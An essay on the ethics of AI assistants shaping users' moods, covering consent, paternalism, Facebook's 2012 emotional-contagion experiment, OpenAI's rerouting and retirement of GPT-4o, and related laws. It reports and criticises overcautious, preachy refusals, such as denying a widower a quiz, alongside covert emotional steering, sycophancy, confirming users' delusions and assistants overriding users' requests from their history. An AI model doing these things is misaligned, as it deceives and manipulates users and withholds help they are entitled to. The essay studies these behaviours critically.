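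An earlier instruction should carry more weight against a later refusal if the person foresaw that refusal. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing. A man who gets maudlin when he drinks could similarly ask his assistant not to help him write to his ex-wife after midnight. When he demands a draft at one in the morning, the assistant can remind him of his instruction and offer to help at breakfast. The delay is short, he chose it for this situation, and he can still write the message himself. If he cancels the instruction while sober, it no longer applies.

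None of this allows an assistant to act on an instruction the user never gave. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which an assistant's accumulated picture of a user overrides her current request without her authorisation. Suppose the teacher asks for a blunt letter to her friend, and the assistant remembers that she usually regrets blunt letters. It may mention this, but it should not quietly write a gentle letter and present it as what she asked for.

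### Facebook's experiment of 2012

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, without asking them, to test the effect on their emotions. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment. Facebook's software identified posts that contained at least one positive or negative word. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed, depending on the user, but it remained on the friend's own page. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what users wrote.

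| Posts Facebook hid | Change in positive words, per 10,000 written | Change in negative words, per 10,000 written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −10 | +4 |
| Negative | +6 | −7 |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 of a standard deviation, a third of the tiny difference between emotional and political conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial. (The paper gives the smallest as 0.001, probably a misprint for 0.01, since its test statistic is larger than that of the effect listed as 0.008.) The researchers measured words rather than feelings, and someone whose friends sound gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact. In response to the objection that the effects are small, they pointed out that even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across all of Facebook.

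The scandal was about consent. The paper said that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". Two of the authors were at Cornell University, but the university's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. A month after publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had not been obliged to follow the federal rules on research, but he was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

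Some scholars defended the experiment, and *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer as urging researchers to do more like it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes what Meyer and colleagues call the "A/B illusion", which is part of the defence. People object when someone randomly compares two policies, even though they would have accepted either one for everybody. Facebook was already choosing which posts to show, and users had no more say in that than in the experiment.

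This is a fair point about inconsistency, but we could also resolve it by asking for consent to the ordinary filtering. The experiment was also not a choice between two harmless designs, because the researchers expected that hiding positive posts would make users' own posts less positive. Users had no chance to decline, including any who were already depressed that week.

### Three paramedics and their assistants

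Suppose three paramedics come off the same shift, on which a child died. The first asks her assistant to help her calm down so that she can sleep. She knows what she wants and can stop whenever she likes, so her consent is about as good as it can be at that hour. But like Ellen's agreement to "some sedation", it has limits. It doesn't cover changing her mind about whether the crew should have arrived sooner. If she seems to be blaming herself unfairly, the assistant can ask whether she wants to talk about that now or tomorrow.

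The second talks to a companion app. When she installed it, she accepted terms that said it would "personalise your experience to support your wellbeing". Facebook's users had agreed to much the same thing. The terms do not explain how the app will respond to a child's death. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* of 2025 requires consent to be specific, informed and revocable, and does not count acceptance of broad terms of use that mention AI among other things. Her agreement would not meet that standard, but the Act's consent rule would not protect her anyway, because it covers licensed therapists who use AI to help with recorded or transcribed sessions.

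The app may also have changed since she agreed. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) points out that a provider can alter an AI therapist's personality mid-treatment, from outside the conversation. One man in Vecchione and colleagues' study had built a romantic companion on GPT-4o and felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it withdrew the model. Some changes make an assistant safer, and a company should not need every user's permission to fix a dangerous fault. But it could still announce changes to how the app handles feelings and let people decide again whether to use it for that purpose.

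The third paramedic only wants help swapping a shift. Her assistant detects that she sounds upset and, between questions about dates, starts to steer her towards feeling better about the day. She cannot consent to this or refuse it, because she does not know it is happening. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models flatter users more when the conversation is emotional, and warns that covert steering treats people as something to manage. It also claims that the system adjusts its replies strategically to keep users engaged, but an increase in flattery does not prove this. Whether or not anyone intended the influence, she has not agreed to it.

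*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that assistants tried to steer the conversation in about 43% of turns, and that users followed in 18.3% of all turns. The assistants were steering topics and next steps, not moods, and most of this was probably harmless. Still, it suggests that users often follow an assistant's lead.

An assistant shouldn't need consent for every kind word. A colleague who heard the third paramedic's voice would speak gently without asking first, and an assistant may do the same. Steering her feelings is different because it adds an aim beyond helping with the shift, while gentleness only affects how the assistant helps. A useful check is whether the assistant could openly say what it is doing. Asking "That sounds like an awful day. Do you want to talk about it, or just sort out the shift?" leaves the choice to her.

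### When there is nobody else to talk to

Even the first paramedic's consent looks weaker if she asked the assistant only because she could not afford a counsellor. Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants were in that position. One could not afford $200 for a session, or even an online therapy company's reduced rate. Others had lost their insurance or did not want to burden their friends. One woman said she wished she had a person to talk to but did not have one.

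The participants knew a good deal about the risks but kept using their chatbots. Several complained that the chatbot agreed with everything, and some had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that warning labels will not solve the problem, because these people lack options rather than information. The sample was small and probably more reflective than most users, and the researchers say they began with the view that current rules are inadequate. Information did help some participants who had an alternative. One moved away from companion apps after learning how they manipulate people who say goodbye, and several chose a chatbot for its privacy policy.

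Consent can be valid even when a person has only one option. If only one drug can treat a woman's cancer, she can still freely agree to take it. Kolber's insurer is different because it would help create the pressure to take the pill by paying for the pill and not for therapy. A chatbot company did not cause the shortage of therapists, so it does not wrong a lonely man merely by offering him a chatbot to talk to.

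But the man cannot easily go elsewhere, so his staying is weak evidence that he accepts how the company treats him. A village's only doctor could not defend rough treatment by pointing out that her patients keep coming back. Even if the man agreed to be comforted, he did not necessarily agree to an assistant that ends every reply with another question to keep him talking.

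## Mood-shaping and paternalism

A company may keep a lonely man talking simply because it makes money that way. Developers also try to change users' moods for the users' own good, and some people think good intentions can make up for a lack of consent. Philosophers call such interference paternalism, and they disagree about when it is permissible.

### What makes an influence paternalistic

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person treats another paternalistically if three conditions hold:

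1. What the first person does, or leaves undone, interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first person does it only because they believe it will make the other better off, or will promote the other's interests or values.

The second condition can hold even if nobody has refused, because people may not know what is happening to them. The paramedic who only wanted to swap a shift did not know that her assistant had begun steering her towards feeling better. Paternalism also does not have to aim at influencing anyone's decisions. A doctor who falsely tells a dying man that he has no fatal disease may only want to keep him from becoming depressed.

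The third condition requires acting only for the user's good, which excludes a company that calms its users partly because calm users renew their subscriptions. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* leaves out "only", so its definition fits commercial products better. A company that steers users' moods purely for profit is not paternalistic under either definition, but that does not excuse it, because it cannot claim to be helping them.

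Soft paternalists would interfere only when a person's choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary. Arneson (1998) defines the view in much the same way in *Paternalism*. In the usual example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

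Kolber uses the two words differently. He calls interference soft if it serves the person's own reflective values and hard if it imposes values the person rejects. Ben-Moshe draws a similar line between "internal" and "external" paternalism. These distinctions and Mill's can classify the same case differently. The teacher who wants her old friend back might ask an assistant to soothe her every night, knowing that this keeps her from ringing. If the assistant tricked her into ringing, that would be soft in Kolber's sense because it would serve her own values, but hard in the usual sense because it would override a voluntary choice.

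### The widower's two evenings

One Sunday, a widower who wants to spend the evening being sad types the lyrics of his wedding song to an AI assistant. The assistant suggests a breathing exercise, then a walk, then listing things he is grateful for. On Monday he has had enough of grief and asks for a quiz about the 1970s. The assistant tells him that avoiding his feelings may slow his recovery, and asks how he is really doing.

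On both evenings the assistant puts a developer's idea of healthy mourning ahead of his own. Whether it also interferes with his autonomy depends on how it does this. He can easily turn down a breathing exercise, but if the assistant had a policy of answering his sad messages in steadily brighter language, he would not know there was anything to turn down. Refusing him a quiz is not obviously an interference, since nobody owes him one, but it would be if the assistant pretended it could not write quizzes, or kept promising one after just a few more questions about his wife.

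The Council worries that people who are spared pain will not learn to cope with it, which is a respectable argument for withholding relief. Kolber calls this the "tough love" concern. He points out that many people with good coping skills have never been in a car crash or suffered a violent crime, so working through such events cannot be essential to learning those skills. He also mentions research in which people with narcissistic personalities recovered from trauma especially well, though the same traits put other people off, so it is not obvious that we should want everyone to develop whatever helps people recover.

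Some people do grow through suffering. Nicolaou and Mecacci (2022), in *To whom do our Memories Belong?*, cite research that found such growth in some child survivors of the Holocaust. But they add that not everyone grows, and a person can have a new appreciation of life and still have nightmares. A developer cannot know which of these will be true of the widower.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues make a more modest case for friction in *The Code That Binds Us*. They worry that an assistant that always agrees will discourage people from questioning themselves, and that people may come to expect the same ease from friends. But they do not think everyone should have to use an assistant for self-improvement, and say such a demand would be hard to defend even between humans. This limit seems right. The assistant could tell the widower once that some people find it helps to talk, and then write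 the quiz.

### Advice, duties and freedom of memory

Kolber gives a general reason for treating such matters as advice. He calls the Council's worries about coping, identity and genuine experience "prudential", because they concern how well a person's own life goes rather than what that person owes others. He doubts that people have real obligations to themselves. A man who owed it to himself to face his grief could release himself, just as his sister could forgive a debt he owed her, and an obligation he can cancel at will hardly binds him. So prudential concerns may help patients and doctors decide, but the law needs a further reason to restrict people, such as evidence that a drug is addictive. Duties to others can also provide a reason, as when a bystander is the only person who saw a rapist's face.

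A man who avoids his grief at sixty could harm himself at seventy, and his older self cannot yet consent to that. This gives his friends a reason to speak to him, but it is a poor reason for a software company to make him face his grief.

Covert mood-shaping could also harm people other than its target. In an example he admits is fanciful, Kolber imagines a man who suspects that someone has erased some of his memories, including his memory of the erasure. The suspicion could devastate him even if it were false, and it would be plausible once people knew such erasure was possible. Similarly, if people learned that assistants secretly cheered up some users, a woman who woke up feeling better about her divorce might wonder whether an assistant was responsible. Objecting to secret influence for her sake is not paternalistic, because it protects her from the effects of what companies do to others.

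Kolber concludes that people have a "freedom of memory", because the case for broad restrictions is weak and people have an interest in controlling their own minds. He means a bundle of rights that nobody has yet fully defined. It may include rights to dampen or strengthen one's memories, keep them private, and use them as evidence in court. It may also include rights against other people, such as an employer who wants to sharpen a worker's memory by force or anyone who secretly plants a false one. He accepts narrow limits, such as requiring a prescription, and leaves others to decide exactly where the limits should lie.

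Nicolaou and Mecacci use human rights to reach a similar conclusion. They think the right to mental health is by itself too vague to support memory dampening, because other treatments exist. They rely mainly on cognitive liberty, a person's right to control their own mind, and argue that an adequately informed patient with PTSD should be able to choose dampening even if it leaves society somewhat worse off.

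People seem to value having the choice of memory dampening more than the treatment itself. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* (Nash, Berkowitz and Roche, 2016) cites a survey in which 54% of people said they would want the option of a memory-dampening drug after a violent crime, but only 18% said they would take it.

If Kolber's freedom of memory also covers moods, the widower may seek comfort or refuse it, and nobody may change his mood without his knowledge. But this freedom does not oblige any particular company to comfort him, just as a right to take a drug does not oblige a firm to make it.

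### Children, delusions and crises

These arguments assume a competent adult. Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with such an adult has to justify it, but that with a child, the burden falls on those who object. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced controls for the parents of users aged 13 and over. Parents could switch off the chatbot's memory, and rules for age-appropriate replies would apply by default. The system would also notify parents if it detected that their child was in acute distress.

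Most parents would want that notification. But if a fifteen-year-old is distressed because her father hits her, the notification may go to him. OpenAI said experts would help it design the feature to support trust between parents and teenagers, but this girl has good reason not to trust her father. Interference is easier to justify when the person is a child, but it still has to be good for the child.

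Delusions raise a different problem, because the person may be an adult who knows what he wants. For example, a man may believe his neighbours are sending him messages through the radiators and stay up every night to decode them. His choice is based on a false belief, so a soft paternalist may intervene. The assistant can decline to help with the decoding, say that air in the pipes makes noises like that, and ask when he last slept.

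Often the assistant would not have to go against the user's wishes. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports in which users told a chatbot that they were frightened or unsure, but the chatbot kept confirming the story. One user had asked it for a sanity check, so an honest answer would have given him what he asked for.

It is harder to say whether an assistant may pretend to believe the man with the radiators to coax him into seeing a doctor. Someone who judges actions only by their results might approve. But the man already suspects that people are deceiving him, and discovering the pretense would confirm his suspicion.

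Nearly every position permits some interference in a suicidal crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist argument, based on what we would all agree to if we had suitable knowledge and motives. On this argument, we know that anyone can become depressed, so we would accept short interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is ill and try to treat the illness. Followers of Kant often reject paternalism altogether because it relies on force and lies, but an assistant can ask a man whether he is thinking of killing himself and help him reach someone without using either.

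It is hard to tell who is in crisis. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves a real crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 people who are in crisis and 9,990 who are not, so about eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to one kind question, but not if it leads the company to call the user's mother.

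A doctor who worries too readily bothers only her own patients, but a company that sets its detector badly bothers millions of people. Doing nothing would not avoid the problem, because Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of the AI distorting a user's picture of reality in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a company handling ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 with that risk, though not all of them would leave the user with a false belief. Manzini and colleagues add that users cannot hold an assistant to account in the ordinary ways, because it does not suffer from their anger or disappointment. They have to complain to the company instead, which they can do only if they know what it did.

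### The therapist who plants a memory

To study how much people mind a secret intervention that works, Nash and colleagues asked 758 adults in Britain and the United States to imagine being dangerously obese and seeing a therapist. In the scenario, after several sessions of talking about childhood meals, they eat better and begin to lose weight. Months later, the therapist confesses to having planted false memories. Some participants read that the memories were of loving asparagus and broccoli as a child, and others that they were of being sick after eating ice cream and donuts.

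The participants then rated how far they agreed that such treatment would be acceptable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.93 for treating themselves and 3.78 for treating other people. Although both averages were close to the middle of the scale, the most common answer was that the treatment would be entirely unacceptable, and a sizeable minority gave it the highest rating. Pleasant false memories were slightly more acceptable than unpleasant ones, and reading about the public cost of obesity made no reliable difference.

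In a second study, 240 people explained their views in their own words. The table shows the main reasons. Each person could give more than one.

| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Against: it could have harmful consequences | 37% |
| Against: the end does not justify the means | 32% |
| Against: people could abuse it | 14% |
| Against: the patient has not consented | 10% |
| For: the end justifies the means | 36% |
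| For: it adds a treatment option | 6% |
| For: some people need outside help | 6% |

Only 10% objected to the lack of consent, but 23% said that consent would make the treatment more acceptable. Some suggested that patients could agree in advance to "deceptive" treatments without knowing the details. When the researchers asked about a therapist who never confessed, 23% thought this was worse, while 7% thought it was better because the truth might undo the benefit or upset the patient.

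The story favours the therapist because people know that the treatment worked. So many still rejected it that they seem to care about more than the result. But the survey cannot show that they are right, and their answers might change if they or someone they loved were dangerously ill. Kolber's freedom of memory would rule out the therapy because it includes a right not to have someone secretly implant false memories, though it would still allow a patient to ask for a false memory.

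### Rerouted conversations and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a dispute of this kind in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o, a model known for pleasing people, from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company brought the model back for paying subscribers after users objected strongly, some of whom had grown attached to it.

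On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models take longer to work out their answers. The company said it chose them because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to prompt into breaking them.

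By the end of the month, GPT-4o users were protesting again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the company was testing a system that might switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the switches were temporary and decided message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that the model could therefore change without the user noticing.

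If we take OpenAI's stated reason at face value, the rerouting meets all three conditions for paternalism, because it replaced a model the user had chosen, without asking, for the user's benefit. For people in acute distress, this is soft paternalism, and there is a good case for it. But "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. The widower with his wedding song is emotional but competent, and if he has chosen GPT-4o for its warmth, switching him to another model overrides an informed choice. Ellen's doctors also set aside a preference she had stated while calm, but they had only seconds to decide.

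OpenAI's failure to tell users about the switch when it happened was harder to defend than the switch itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ways of influencing people's choices by how open they are. Students in a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level can see where the fruit is but may not guess why, whereas a health warning on a cigarette packet makes its purpose plain. OpenAI explained its purpose publicly but left users to discover the switch for themselves, and people rarely ask about something they do not suspect.

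OpenAI could have solved this with a one-line notice in the chat. The notice would not necessarily have made the safer reply less effective. The encyclopedia cites a study of choices about end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew why someone had chosen it. That study did not involve people in distress, so OpenAI would have had to test the notice on its own users.

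On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users preferred its manner and wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, but that only 0.1% of users now chose it on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were rebelling, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold.

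The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. It also amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Still, low use is an ordinary reason to drop a product. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it dropped the GPT-5.1 models a month later. Unless OpenAI had a further motive, withdrawing the model was not paternalistic.

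Retiring a model could still wrong people who depend on it. Manzini and colleagues note that when the maker of the companion app Replika removed some features, users felt they had lost a best friend. They argue that a developer who creates dependence takes on a commitment to users' needs. That commitment cannot require keeping every model forever, but it does suggest giving someone who talks to a model every night more than two weeks' notice. The protests do not prove that the model was good for the protesters, because their attachment may have shaped their judgement, as with reflective endorsement.

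OpenAI has since tried to correct both kinds of mistake. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 let users adjust its style if they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and quotes the company's promise to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". OpenAI has also described "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs, kept for a limited time and used only for serious safety concerns. These could help when a man mentions suicide in one chat and asks about doses of his medicine in the next. But the assistant may also treat him more warily because of a bad night he would prefer to forget, so he should at least be able to find out why.

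### Choosing a coach

Anderson and colleagues want users to decide in advance how much an assistant may challenge them. Users would choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that pushes back when it matters. A coach would have to give a brief reason for disagreeing, based on the evidence or on the user's stated goals. The user could overrule it or switch roles at any time.

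This would settle most of the widower's complaints. On Monday he could pick the concierge and get his quiz. If he had chosen the coach because he wanted to start seeing people again, it could remind him that his brother had invited him over, and he could still say no. If he did, the coach could write the message cancelling the visit without telling him that staying at home was a good idea.

Anderson and colleagues concede that choice does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people. Someone choosing between "supportive" and "challenging" after a bad day will probably pick the first. Anderson and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit these design choices.

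A more serious problem is that the people most at risk are the least likely to choose a coach. The man with the radiators thinks he needs a better decoder, not someone to challenge him. A woman who relies on constant reassurance may avoid the coach because it would stop reassuring her. If only careful people opt in, the company could cite the coach as proof of its concern while the default assistant kept flattering everyone else.

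Making the coach the default would reach more people, since most people stick with defaults. Employers rely on the same tendency when they enrol staff in a pension automatically. But most employees want money in old age, while many people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a kind word do not want coaching. Anderson and colleagues also warn that people tend to resist heavy-handed guidance.

A better answer is to apply the basic protections in every role. Even the concierge should not confirm a delusion, and it should respond to a suicidal message. Soft paternalism supports both rules, and the rule against confirming delusions is also partly a matter of honesty. The choice of role would govern everything beyond that minimum. Anderson and colleagues' assistant would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep, point them out, and ask whether the user wanted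 a different mode. Some users would say no, which is their right unless the choice is uninformed or involuntary.

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied how 305 people reacted to AI support in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted systems that acted entirely on their own, even when they did not think such actions reduced their autonomy.

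### What the law forbids and requires

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with deception, crises and dependence, and have said less about well-meant influence on moods. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban has the same harm requirement and protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

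An assistant that secretly cheered up the widower would probably not break either rule, because he makes no harmful decision. Even an AI version of the false-memory therapist might not violate Article 5 if the only effect was that its patients ate more broccoli, although it could break other laws, such as those on medical consent.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. The law leaves operators largely free to decide how warm, soothing or challenging the chatbot should be with adults.

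China's internet regulator went much further in its draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them dependent. It would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when either became extreme. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Children would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. The final rules may differ from the draft.

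Article 5 would probably not affect OpenAI's rerouting. California requires a response to suicidal users but does not specify which model should give it. The Chinese draft would require something like the rerouting, along with constant monitoring of how users feel. These measures might save some people whom an opt-in coach would never reach. But the company would also have to assess the widower's sadness, and with a detector as error-prone as the one imagined above, it would watch many people who needed no help.

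### When an intervention is impermissible

The law therefore permits many things that an assistant should not do. An attempt to change a user's mood is impermissible if any condition in the table holds. People in this debate either hold the positions given or make arguments that imply them.

| Condition | Who would reject the intervention | Who might allow it |
|---|---|---|
| It works only because the user does not know about it, and she would refuse it if she did | Kantians, Kolber, DeGrazia | Consequentialists, if it does enough good |
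| It gives her a false belief about something important, without her agreement | Kantians, Erler, the Council | Consequentialists, and many people in the false-memory survey |
| It overrides an informed and voluntary choice for her own good | Soft paternalists, Kantians, Kolber | Hard paternalists |
| It withholds comfort by trickery or pressure because struggle is supposed to improve her | Kolber, Anderson and colleagues | Hard paternalists who think suffering builds character |
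| It takes away remorse that she owes to someone she has wronged | The Council, Liao and Sandberg if it harms the victim | Anyone who thinks freedom of memory has no limits |
| It exploits her attachment to serve the company | Manzini and colleagues, and all the positions above | None of them |

The main dissenters on secrecy and lies are consequentialists, who judge an act by its results and could fairly say that a particular lie might do a particular person good. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if nobody can reliably tell good cases of paternalism from bad ones, even consequentialists who judge rules by their results should not have a rule that allows it. A company would struggle to tell them apart because it knows only what users type and applies the same policy to millions of them. Once a few users discover the lie, the rest also have reason to doubt any comfort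 they receive.

The hardest case may be a lie told as a small kindness. Suppose a woman's husband drowned when his car went off a bridge, and a doctor tells her that he died instantly, though his death was slow and terrible. Many people would forgive the doctor. If she gives an AI assistant the coroner's report and asks whether he suffered, the assistant should not tell the same lie, not least because she has the report and may read it later. But it does not have to start with the most painful details. It can tell her that the report describes his death in detail and ask how much she wants to know now.
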